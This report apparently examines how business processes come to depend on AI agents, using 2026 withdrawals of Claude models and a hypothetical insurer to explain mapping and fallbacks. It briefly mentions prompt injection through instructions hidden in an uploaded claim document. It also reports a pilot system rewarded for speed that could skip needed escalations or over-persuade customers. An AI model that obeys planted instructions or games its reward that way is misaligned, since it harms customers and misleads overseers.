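# Monitoring how far business processes depend on AI agents: mapping, review and escalation

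## What it means for a business process to depend on an AI agent

A business process depends on an AI agent when it would slow down, fail or give worse results if the organisation lost the agent or the agent's work deteriorated. A business process is a repeatable series of steps that produces a result, such as settling an insurance claim. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and acts through software tools, instead of only producing text. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and handle routine cases, and any of these processes can come to depend on an agent without anyone deciding that it should.

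According to Control Risks, a risk consultancy, most organisations can tell where AI delivers value, but few can identify where they have become dependent on it. The consultancy gives no numbers, but the claim fits the way companies keep records. An inventory of AI tools lists what an organisation has bought or built, not what would happen if it lost one of those tools, which is what determines dependence.

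### Agents, chatbots and scripts

A chatbot answers a message with text, and a person decides what to do with the answer. The same language model becomes an agent when it has access to a policy database, an email account and a payment system, and works through a task until the task is finished. In a claims department, a chatbot tells a policyholder what the policy covers, while an agent reads the claim form, looks up the policy, asks the garage for a missing invoice and issues the payment.

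Surveys distinguish agents from other AI tools in roughly the same way. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey, defines agents as systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow". It counts chatbots separately, and 47% of respondents say their organisations are scaling chatbots across the enterprise, against about 20% for agents.

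Scripted automation, which is much older, also acts on other software, but a programmer writes its steps in advance, such as "if the policy is active and the invoice is under £500, pay it". A case that does not fit the rules stops the script or goes to a person. An agent works out its steps case by case, so it can cope with a handwritten note or an odd invoice, but nobody can list in advance everything it will do. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, adds that the same input may not produce the same output twice, which makes it harder to test agents and investigate incidents. Many processes use both scripts and agents. For example, a script might receive a claim, an agent assess it and another script send the money.

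### How far agents have reached into core processes

The most detailed recent figures come from British finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents a survey that the central bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, the regulator of conduct in financial markets. It drew responses from 196 firms, of which 105 completed the full questionnaire with its detailed questions on agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), a news account of the results. Most of these agents advise people. The share of firms falls steeply as agents gain room to act (a firm can appear in more than one row):

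| What the firm's agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

Only 16% used agents for automated messages to customers. At most 9% used agents, or planned to in the coming year, for sensitive activities such as executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers.

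Across industries, larger organisations are more likely to be scaling AI agents. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 40% of organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue are scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% in 2025. The share among smaller organisations stayed flat at 22%. Agents are most common in IT, knowledge management and software engineering.

Companies that sell AI services publish higher numbers. In a November 2026 survey by the outsourcing firm Genpact, 79% of respondents reported agents in production, but only 20% used them broadly and consistently across functions, according to EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking*. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* reports that 48% of the 1,667 senior executives IBM surveyed said agents act across workflows. These executives were all responsible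 for AI, so they are a poor sample of business at large.

Official statistics for whole economies are far lower. In Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), 19.2% of businesses had used AI of any kind to produce goods or deliver services in the previous year. The agency has no category for agents. The closest is AI-based decision-making systems, whose use rose in a year from 5.7% to 13.7% of AI-using businesses, or from about 0.7% to 2.6% of all Canadian businesses. According to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*, the bureau's figure for AI use of any kind stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026.

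Only a minority of firms still use agents that act inside core processes. Most of these firms are large, and use among large firms is growing quickly. Adoption rates don't measure how many firms could not do without their agents, because a firm that runs one agent may depend on it more than another firm depends on its fifty.

### Services, tolerances and fallbacks

The terms for describing that difference come from operational resilience, the discipline of keeping services going through disruption. A service is what someone outside the organisation receives, and a process is the internal work that produces it. UK financial regulators use the term "important business service" for a service to outside users whose disruption could cause serious harm, and as Shelby explains, they require firms to set an impact tolerance for each one. An impact tolerance is the most disruption to the service that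 the firm has decided in advance it can bear, which can be a length of time or an amount. A fallback is another way of doing the work when the agent is unavailable or people no longer trust it, such as a different model, a set of fixed rules or staff.

A hypothetical insurer receives 1,200 claims a day. An agent settles 1,000 of them from start to finish, including payment, and staff handle the other 200. The service is the payment of claims to policyholders, and the process is claims settlement. The fallback is the staff, who could clear a total of 400 claims a day, a third of the normal load, if the agent stopped. The impact tolerance is a backlog of 2,400 claims, or two days' intake, which management has decided the insurer can tolerate.

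An insurer like this would be ahead of most of British finance, where few firms let agents approve outcomes for customers or start payments. The example is useful because it combines all the ways of depending on an agent.

### Availability, quality and authority

The insurer depends on the agent's availability because it needs the agent running to process 1,000 claims a day. A supplier's outage can make the agent unavailable, and so can a forced withdrawal of the underlying model, which happened twice in 2026. Much of this is outside a firm's control. DIGIT reports that in the Bank of England survey, third-party implementations made up 39% of all AI systems but 53% of those that firms classed as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of such relationships. A loss of availability is at least easy to notice, because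 claims pile up and customers ring.

Dependence on the quality of the agent's work is harder to notice. Shelby uses "silent degradation" to describe a system that keeps responding on time and in the right format while its answers get worse. In his example, a lender moves into a new group of customers and its credit-scoring model fits them less and less well, but every availability measure stays green. A supplier can also cause such a decline by changing the model. If the invented insurer's agent began to underpay water damage claims, the backlog would stay at zero. The impact tolerance counts waiting claims, so it would not reveal the problem. In practice, firms are unevenly equipped to catch such declines. DIGIT reports that 94% of full-survey respondents had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems.

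A firm can depend on an agent for the quality of its decisions even if the agent only advises and people formally make every decision. Most firms in the British survey use agents only to advise. If a claims handler approves nearly everything the agent recommends, the judgement is largely the agent's.

A process can depend on an agent's authority as well as its ability. Control Risks argues that an organisation has delegated authority to a system once the system updates records, prioritises customers or triggers other workflows. The invented insurer has given its agent the right to approve and pay claims, and its process has come to depend on that right. The insurer has no queue to hold 1,000 payments a day for human signature, and no team to sign them. If management lost confidence in the agent and withdrew its right to pay, claims would go unpaid even though the agent was still available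 and its assessments might be sound.

### How dependence builds up

Each form of dependence grows through steps that seem sensible at the time. Dependence on the agent's availability usually starts with growing volume. The insurer's agent might begin as a pilot on a few dozen windscreen claims a day, with a handler ready to take over any of them. The pilot works, so the team adds simple motor claims, then household claims. At some point the agent is handling more claims than the staff could take over, but no alarm goes off because nothing has failed.

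Staff skills change too, as handlers retire or transfer and new recruits learn to deal with exceptions but never settle an ordinary claim unaided. Shelby describes the same drift at a firm with a customer-service assistant and a staffed contact centre that could take over its work. The main risk he sees is that the firm will be tempted to shrink the contact centre below the size the fallback needs. Where the manual process has lapsed altogether, he calls the fallback fictional, even if the firm's register still lists it. His cases are stylised, and the survey evidence suggests that outright job cuts have come more slowly than managers expected. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 39% of respondents expect AI-related declines in their organisation's headcount over the coming year, but also that about twice as many people predicted such declines in last year's survey as now report them. Headcount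 is a crude guide in any case, because a claims department can keep all its people and still lose the skill of settling claims if nobody practises it.

A process depends more on the quality of an agent's work when people check less of it. A handler who reviews every claim in a pilot of 50 cannot review 1,000, so the insurer checks a sample instead, and if the samples turn up few errors, it has a reason to make them smaller. Dependence also grows when other systems start to use the agent's output. Suppose the insurer's finance department forecasts future payouts from the agent's damage estimates, and the fraud team feeds the agent's claim codes into its own screening model. Neither team asked the claims department, since the data was already available, so the claims manager may not know about either use. Errors in the estimates or codes now distort the forecast or the fraud screening as well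 as the claims themselves.

An AI agent's authority tends to grow when temporary exceptions become permanent. For example, an insurer might let an agent pay claims of up to £500, raise the limit to £2,000 when claims surge during a storm, and never lower it again.

Dependence on agents also grows gradually in software development. In a survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it in-house with coding agents. Doing so saves a licence fee and removes a supplier, but it leaves the organisation with agent-written code that its staff may only partly understand, so the next repair probably needs an agent too.

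### Why an agent that cannot be spared is a safety problem

Continuity planning is mostly about losing an agent that people want to keep. The safety problem arises when people want to stop an agent but the business depends on it too heavily to do so. An agent may misbehave because its instructions reward the wrong thing, the model has faults, or an outsider has interfered with it. For instance, a claimant could hide instructions to the agent in an uploaded document, a technique known as prompt injection. Shelby points out that an autonomous component's errors spread at machine speed, before a person can step in. At the invented insurer, a fault that went unnoticed for five days could affect 5,000 settlements.

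If the insurer switches the agent off, nobody is left to settle 800 claims a day. The manager who gives the order causes a certain, visible delay to prevent a harm that may still be only a suspicion, which makes the decision harder. Hesitating is understandable, since policyholders waiting for money after a flood suffer too. But a stop control that is too disruptive to use on suspicion gives little protection in the early hours of an incident, when stopping the agent would prevent the most harm.

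A second copy of the same model in another data centre protects the insurer against an outage, but not against a fault in the model, because the copy has the same fault. Instead of switching the agent off, the insurer could take away its authority and let it draft settlements for people to approve, but only to the extent that people are available to approve them.

An AI system is easier to pause early on, as a case from Control Risks illustrates. The firm advised the chief technology officer of a software company that was piloting AI in a customer-facing workflow. The pilot resolved cases faster and with less human intervention. But its design rewarded speed, and the system could avoid escalating cases that needed a person or become too persuasive with customers. The company measured technical performance separately from these wider effects, so its results looked good. The officer could still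 pause the pilot at that stage, and did so before giving the system more autonomy. This is a consultancy's account of an unnamed client.

Control Risks proposes four questions for an organisation to ask about its use of AI: can it see the AI, stop it, reverse what it has done, and substitute something else for it? A "no" suggests that the AI may be more deeply embedded than the organisation's controls can support. The questions have no thresholds, and the consultancy reports no test of them, so they are best used as a first screen.

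The hypothetical insurer would struggle with several of these. It can see the agent in its own claims system, but may not see it in the finance forecast. It can reopen a claim that the agent wrongly refused, but probably can't recover money paid to a fraudster. Its staff can replace the agent for only a third of the volume. An engineer can revoke the agent's access in minutes, but the insurer can keep the agent off only for as long as it can tolerate 800 more unsettled claims each day.

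## What two forced withdrawals in 2026 showed

The insurer in the last section is invented, but in 2026 the US government twice forced real organisations to give up AI models they were using. In February it ordered the military to stop using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and the removal took about seven months. In June another order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer within hours. The first case is better evidence of dependence because people had built their work around Claude for more than a year. The second mainly shows how little notice customers can get.

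### How the Pentagon removed Claude

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had used a version for national security work since March 2025. By early 2026, Claude was the only AI model running in the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon takes first step toward blacklisting Anthropic*. A source told CBS News that its main task was to sift and summarise large numbers of intelligence reports and pick out patterns faster than an analyst could.

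Much of this work was done without agents. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, describes the deployment as closer to a chatbot. Claude sat on top of existing software and could not set off a weapon. But some developers had built agents on it to search large amounts of data, and many staff wrote software with the coding tool Claude Code, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times. The case therefore covers both agents and a model that only advised people.

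The arrangement ended in a dispute over contract terms. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that the department had many other vendors to choose from, and gave the company until 27 February to agree. The department began to measure its contractors' dependence on Claude on 25 February, a day after this threat to cut off the supply. It asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin to assess how far they relied on Claude, and planned to ask the other large weapons makers too. A senior defence official had already told Axios that Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle".

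Anthropic did not give way, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, with six months to phase Claude out. The formal determination is dated 3 March, and Anthropic received the accompanying notice a day later, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). These different dates help explain why press accounts disagree about when the designation happened.

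In a memo on 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products from their systems within 180 days, including systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare (CBS News, *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*). Contractors had the same period to stop using the products on defence contracts.

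Davies would consider exemptions only for "mission-critical activities directly supporting national security operations where no viable alternative exists". A unit that wanted one had to submit a plan for reducing the risk, and only Davies could approve it. An exempted unit could keep using Claude after the phase-out "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

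The deadline moved twice. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August, and Davies's 180 days on 2 September. On 2 April Davies issued a nearly identical memo that restarted the count, moving the deadline to 29 September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters on 10 September that "about 90%" of the move was complete. He did not say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. *Pentágono corta com a Anthropic* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on 5 October, citing the BBC, that the department had completely stopped using Claude.

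Two courts reached opposite results while the removal continued. The California district court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August, but in a separate case on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The months of continued use are a real instance of the safety problem the insurer faced. In her March memo, Davies called Claude an "unacceptable supply chain risk" and warned that adversaries could exploit its vulnerabilities, with potentially catastrophic results, but the military kept using it in the war with Iran. Whether or not her assessment was sound, the department could not act on it quickly. In mid-March Cameron Stanley, who heads digital and AI work at the Pentagon, expected to need over a month just to begin moving those operations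 off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

### Finding where Claude was in use

When Axios asked about the Pentagon's question, a spokesperson for Boeing's defence division said it had no active contracts with Anthropic. Lockheed Martin confirmed only that the Pentagon had been in touch. A list of contracts is the easiest thing to check, but it would have missed much of what the Pentagon needed to know. The department itself used Claude through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, and its contractors sold it products that contained Claude or that they had built with it. These dependencies are indirect. They run through a supplier, a supplier's supplier or another agent, so a firm can have one without signing anything with Anthropic.

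The detailed search started late. Memos published in Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) show how the order moved down the hierarchy. The Air Force did not issue its own version until 21 May, seven weeks after Davies's second memo, although the text filled less than a page. On 9 July, with 98 of the 180 days gone, the Air Force Research Laboratory wrote to its contractors, asking them to find every use of Anthropic's products in their systems, report it by 1 August and remove it by 1 September. Some contractors had heard earlier, but one that learned of the deadline from this letter had 23 days to search its systems.

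Breaking Defense points out that this may not have been enough. Software companies subcontract to one another and build on one another's products, so the user of an application may be unable to tell that it relies on Claude. Compiling an accurate inventory can be complex, even before anyone removes any code.

Contractors also had to work out what counted as use. The laboratory's letter covered all products and services from Anthropic and its affiliates. Government lawyers had interpreted the designation more narrowly in the California case, according to the legal briefing *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. They told the court that it did not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, as a tool to write software for a national security system, though the department could still forbid this by other means. A contractor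 whose programmers used Claude Code could therefore have had a great deal to report under the letter even if it had nothing to report under the designation.

Some smaller firms, which have fewer systems to search than an air force, did not wait for a definition. Within about a week of the February announcement, ten defence start-ups backed by J2 Ventures had pulled back from using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. J2's managing partner said that most of its portfolio companies held large defence contracts and read the requirements very strictly.

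The Pentagon was looking for only one named supplier and could compel its contractors to answer, but the search still took months. An ordinary company would have less leverage over its suppliers. It would be better placed if it had asked them about their dependence on AI before a forced withdrawal, and the next section covers methods for doing this.

### Replacing the model

Estimates of how long the replacement would take ranged from minutes to a year and a half, largely because people were estimating different jobs. A source close to Palantir, the defence software company that hosted Claude inside secure military networks, told Scientific American that installing another model on a classified network is simple. Everything built around the model takes longer, because engineers have to disconnect each integration separately and the replacement has to pass security reviews. Joe Saunders, the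 chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a new system to replace an existing one would take 12 to 18 months.

| Job | Time | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Swap one model for another on a classified network | Minutes | Scientific American |
| Start moving off Claude in the Iran operations | More than a month | Stanley, in March |
| Recertify systems that run on Anthropic's products | Possibly months | A contractor, in Air Force Times |
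| Certify a new system in place of an old one | 12 to 18 months | Saunders, in Air Force Times |
| Complete "about 90%" of the move | About six and a half months from the ban | Michael, in September |
| End all use | Just over seven months from the ban | The BBC, as cited by Ferreira |

The whole removal took less time than Saunders expected for certification alone. The Pentagon had some advantages that most organisations would lack. Before the ban, Elon Musk's company xAI had signed a deal to enter the classified systems, and OpenAI announced one within hours of the ban. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help with the move. The department also approves software for its own networks, so it could presumably approve the replacements first, which a bank waiting for someone else's approval could not do.

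The speed of the removal is also hard to judge because there are conflicting accounts of one important system, the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Michael said on 10 September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", but sources told the BBC that Claude was still in Maven shortly before October.

*The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that on 8 June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems. If Maven was among the systems still waiting for a replacement, it had moved at most three months before Michael spoke, and his phrase would be only just accurate.

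The two accounts could both be true if they refer to different parts of Maven. Two people familiar with the system told Reuters that it used many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, and one of them said that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software as well as replace the model. Palantir might have sent users' questions to a new model by the summer but left some of the older workflows running on Claude, or it might have moved most military users but not all of them. Both explanations are guesses. Settling the matter would take stronger evidence than Michael's statement, such as a log of the last request that Maven sent to Claude, because Michael had negotiated against Anthropic and had a reason to present the removal as easy.

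### Retraining the people

While the replacements were on their way, some staff went back to doing some of Claude's work by hand. One official told Reuters that people were using tools such as Microsoft Excel for tasks like querying large datasets. The work continued. The official called the change wasteful but gave no figure for how much slower it was.

Other staff delayed. A Pentagon technologist said that some colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. That work added to their dependence during the phase-out. The chief information officer of another federal agency also planned to move slowly, expecting Anthropic and the government to settle before the deadline. Contractors faced a similar choice between moving fully to a rival and withdrawing in a way that would let them return quickly. Waiting was not foolish while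 lawsuits were pending and the deadline kept moving, but it would have left less time to switch if they still had to.

Claude's heaviest users stood to lose the most from the switch, because they had learned by trial and error which of its answers needed a second look. Lauren Kahn worried that they would go on checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. She expected the early stages to bring a slightly higher risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The same could happen at the hypothetical insurer. A claims handler who knows that the current model misreads garage invoices might keep checking invoices after a switch, even if the new model reads them correctly but gets the policy limits wrong.

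Kahn was making a prediction in March, and the later evidence about users is limited. Michael said in September that military users of Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either. An IT contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Neither gave error rates from before and after the change, which an organisation would need to tell whether its decisions had got worse.

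Which model people prefer may also matter less than what they can do with the one they have. One US official told Vincent that with his own Claude subscription, he could do in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. He attributed the difference to access. On GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, he could not build agents or connect a model to his inbox. His complaint was about that platform, not the classified move, but it shows how a replacement model can be as good as the old one and still leave a user unable to do the same job.

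### The June suspension

The second withdrawal had no phase-out period. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). Fable 5 ran on the underlying Mythos model, with safeguards to keep users from its most powerful cybersecurity abilities. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive that barred it from giving any foreign national access to either model. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Jeremy Kahn, 2026) reports that by shortly after midnight the company had announced it was disabling both.

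The directive took effect immediately and applied to foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to The Free Press Journal. Anthropic shut the models down for all users, including Americans, arguing that an order this broad left it no choice. The company described the order as the recall of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Mythos 5 had far fewer users, since Anthropic had opened Mythos to just over 150 organisations earlier that month.

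Customers had no way to foresee the order, and the government published neither its text nor its legal basis. Officials told Anthropic that they had acted after learning of a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, which the company considered a narrow problem. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) suggests that the order probably rested on an export control law under which the Commerce Department can inform a company by private letter that it needs a licence. The department has often used such letters for sales of chips to China, but never on this scale.

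Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available and were the obvious substitute for anyone already connected to the company's systems. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes customers and security specialists on what they had lost, but does not report what anyone switched to. More than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote to the government that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official who now runs an advisory firm, said that many companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences. She warned that a blunt restriction could slow software repairs and "push workarounds into less transparent channels".

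These complaints are mostly about interrupted experiments and weaker future defences. None of the people quoted described a business process that had stopped. This is unsurprising three days after a release, when few firms could have moved a core process onto either model and even fewer could have let their old methods lapse. The suspension is therefore poor evidence about deep dependence. Gloster's warning about workarounds matters more for anyone who keeps an inventory, because staff who find their own replacement for a withdrawn model create an unrecorded dependency.

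The length of the suspension was as hard to predict as its start. In mid-June, prediction markets put the chance of a US restoration by 1 July at roughly 58% to 67%, according to Tech Jack Solutions, which also corrected its own report that Fable 5 had come back on 18 June. Some organisations regained Mythos 5 from 27 June, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June, MeriTalk reports. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. If the insurer's agent had run on Fable 5 alone, with no other model ready, its staff would have fallen 800 claims further behind each day and reached the limit of 2,400 after three days, more than two weeks before the model came back.

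After its return, Fable 5 would pass some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to Opus 4.8, according to RANE (2026). A customer who had tested Fable 5 on such tasks in June could not assume that the results still held in July. Anthropic announced the change, but a firm that only checked whether the service was responding would have missed it.

The date of return also depended on how a customer reached the model. On 1 July Anthropic restored access through the platforms it controlled, such as its API and Claude Code, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. A firm that bought access through another company's cloud would have had to ask that company when its access would return.

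### Three providers down on one morning

In both withdrawals, an organisation with a second supplier would have been much better off. Michael drew that conclusion in September, when he called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". An outage a week earlier had exposed a weakness in using a second supplier as the remedy.

On the morning of 3 September, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had trouble at the same time. Outages are common, but it is unusual for all three to go down together, as Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted while it was happening. The providers' own explanations, collected in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), differ:

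| Service | Disruption on 3 September (Pacific Time) | Provider's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex | From about 7:43 am, with a fix at about 8:17 am; a second period of errors later | A routing error for the first period |
| Claude, including Claude Code and the programming interface | During the morning, ending by 9:16 am | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | About three and a half hours for some services | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis |

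Most businesses could have waited this out. If claims reach the invented insurer evenly around the clock, an agent that stops for three and a half hours leaves about 150 of them unsettled, far below the tolerance of 2,400. A company whose agent answers customers live would have been affected immediately. If it planned to switch from ChatGPT to Claude, that could have failed during the half hour when it was most needed. Both providers reported raised error rates rather than a total stop, though, so some requests would have got through.

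Nobody has confirmed a common cause. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the failures were a coincidence or came from a shared dependency that outsiders could not see. A shared dependency is worth taking seriously because SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, apologised to its "impacted compute partners", so other companies were running work in the Memphis centre when it failed. Xinhua's report doesn't identify them. If a rival AI provider was among them, a customer could have paid two suppliers to avoid depending on one, even though both relied on the same building. The customer might not have been able to tell this from either contract.

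## Building the dependency map

A dependency map is a maintained record of how an organisation's services, processes, agents, models, suppliers and people rely on one another. For example, a company that pays two AI suppliers can't tell whether both depend on the same computing centre unless it records what each one relies on.

British financial firms already map the resources that each important business service needs, as regulators expect. Including AI agents in these maps is newer. Shelby proposes a register of AI dependencies indexed by service, and other researchers have proposed dependency graphs, agent cards and new log formats. They have mostly tried these ideas on small examples, so an organisation that adopts them now is partly experimenting.

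### What the map contains

The map is a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows (links). Eight types of node cover most cases: services, processes, agents, models, tools, data sources, suppliers and people. A tool is any software that an agent acts through, such as a payment system. Each arrow points from a node to one it relies on, for example from claims settlement to the claims agent.

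Because the arrows all point the same way, people can follow them forwards from a service to find everything it needs, or backwards from a model to find every service that would be disrupted if the model suddenly became unavailable. The Pentagon's contractors had to identify such services under a deadline.

An arrow alone is too little to act on. Each link also needs six fields, filled in here for the invented insurer's most important one:

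| Field | What it records | Claims settlement relies on the claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The person who answers for the link | The claims manager |
| Share of volume | How much of the work uses the link | 1,000 of 1,200 claims a day (83%) |
| Permissions | What the agent may read, change or approve | Read policies and invoices; pay claims of up to £2,000 |
| Fallback | How the work continues without it | Staff, up to 400 claims a day in total |
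| Evidence | How the organisation knows the link exists | Interview with the manager; claims system log |
| Last confirmed | When someone last checked | 14 October 2026 |

Dependency shares multiply along a chain. If 83% of claims go through the agent, and the agent looks up car part prices in a database for 60% of its claims, then losing the database affects about half of all claims (0.83 × 0.60 ≈ 0.50).

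The evidence field matters because some links are much better supported than others. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes a prototype that audits agents and separates confirmed findings from risks and unknowns. It is meant to avoid claims about private settings it has not been shown. Its findings matched the expected ones in all six scenarios, though Levy and Berger wrote those scenarios themselves. A dependency map can also separate what is confirmed from what is unknown. An empty fallback field could mean that no fallback exists or that nobody asked, so whoever fills in the map should write "none" or "unknown".

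### Why a list of approved suppliers is not a map

Many organisations already keep a list of approved AI suppliers, which helps them find contracts and know whom to contact. But the list doesn't show which business processes depend on each supplier. For example, it may name a model's developer without showing whether the model is used to draft newsletters or pay claims.

The list also stops at the first supplier. Merritt Baer, the chief security officer of the AI security company Enkrypt AI, told VentureBeat that when companies think they have approved a vendor, they have approved "an interface, not the underlying system". The model may come from one or two suppliers further down, as Claude did in products that contractors sold to the Pentagon. Some use never went through purchasing. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Pentagon Sanctions Expose Enterprise AI's Emerging Vendor Risks* reports that Claude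 spread in many companies as developers connected it to their own programs and consultants put its output into their reports.

Baer advises mapping "execution paths, not vendors". An execution path is the chain of calls that a piece of work sets off, such as from a claims portal to an agent, then to a model and a payment system. She recommends logging these calls at a point they all pass through. The log should show which service made each call, where it went and how sensitive the data was.

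She gives security leaders 30 days for this and three other steps, including a removal test and questions to suppliers. That seems realistic for calls that already pass through one point in a company's own network, but optimistic for suppliers' products, given that the Pentagon's search took months. Logged paths also leave out much of what the map needs, such as whether staff could take over the work.

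### Interviews, from the service down

The top-down method starts with a list of services and the owners of the processes behind them. An interviewer goes through a few recent cases with each owner, asking who or what did each step, what the owner would do if that person or system were unavailable tomorrow, and who receives the result. The answers supply the upper part of the map and are often the only source for the owner and fallback fields.

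Interviewers can also ask how anyone would notice if the agent stopped working correctly, and who would be alerted. Levy and Berger describe the legal department of a large aerospace company, where staff had built an agent that began to handle sensitive work. When someone there asked these questions, nobody could answer. An interviewer who gets no answer should record the link's owner as unknown, even if the agent's creator is present.

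Interviews miss whatever the process owner doesn't know. Shelby explains that AI often enters below the level at which firms catalogue their services, inside a purchased product or through a delivery team that adds it to a workflow. People also tend to underestimate how much AI is in use. SecureWorld's *Shadow AI's Next Act* reports research by ThreatDown, part of the security company Malwarebytes, in which 74% of organisations were running more AI tools than they expected. The organisations estimated that about a third of their employees used AI tools day to day, but the actual median was 58%.

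Some interviewees won't mention a tool they know about because nobody approved it. An interviewer can reduce this problem by promising that nobody will get into trouble for an honest answer. Collecting existing records before the interviews also helps. Shelby observes that the teams who govern AI models and the teams who keep services running rarely share a register, so each may have only part of the information.

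### Gateway logs and traces

The bottom-up methods start from records that software already keeps. One such record is the log of a model gateway, a server that a company puts between its programs and the AI models they use. The gateway passes each program's requests to the models and logs them. The log shows which programs call which models and how often.

Call counts can exceed the number of cases handled, since an agent may call a model ten times to settle one claim. The gateway log also lists programs by technical name, so someone has to work out which business process each one belongs to. The gateway can't log calls that bypass it, such as those from an employee's personal subscription, a coding agent with a direct connection or a model inside a supplier's product.

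A distributed trace follows one request through every program that handles it and records each timed step as a span. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for such records, has drafted a format for agents called *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. In this format, starting an agent, calling a model and using a tool each produce a span. The span can include the agent's name and version, the model requested, the model that responded, and the data source.

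For a water damage claim, the insurer's trace might contain a span for the start of the agent's work, several for model calls, one for the policy database and one for the payment. There is a possible link between an agent and each thing it called. Grouping a month of traces by claim shows what share of claims used each link.

OpenTelemetry warns that the provider name in a span is based on the information available to the recording software and may differ from the model's actual provider. Several companies accept requests in the same format as OpenAI's, and some of them pass requests on to other companies' models, so a span could name OpenAI when another company's model handled the request. Whoever builds the map should check the model names and the server address, as OpenTelemetry suggests, before drawing an arrow to a supplier.

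The format is also unfinished. It moved to its own repository in June 2026 and had no official release by 21 August (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). Companies can already use it, but they may have to adjust their queries when field names change.

Traces cover only software that someone has set up to produce them. They also end when a result leaves that software, so they can't show that an analyst copied a figure into a spreadsheet.

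### Agents that call other agents

An agent can hand part of its task to another agent, which may hand part of that to a third. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten practitioners and experts on AI governance and surveyed 370 executives for Credo AI, which sells governance software. Interviewees worried about long chains of agents. In one example, a company's agent talks to a supplier's agent, which can then reach a fourth or fifth company without authorisation. One interviewee wanted to see an application's direct connections first, then its second- and third-degree connections.

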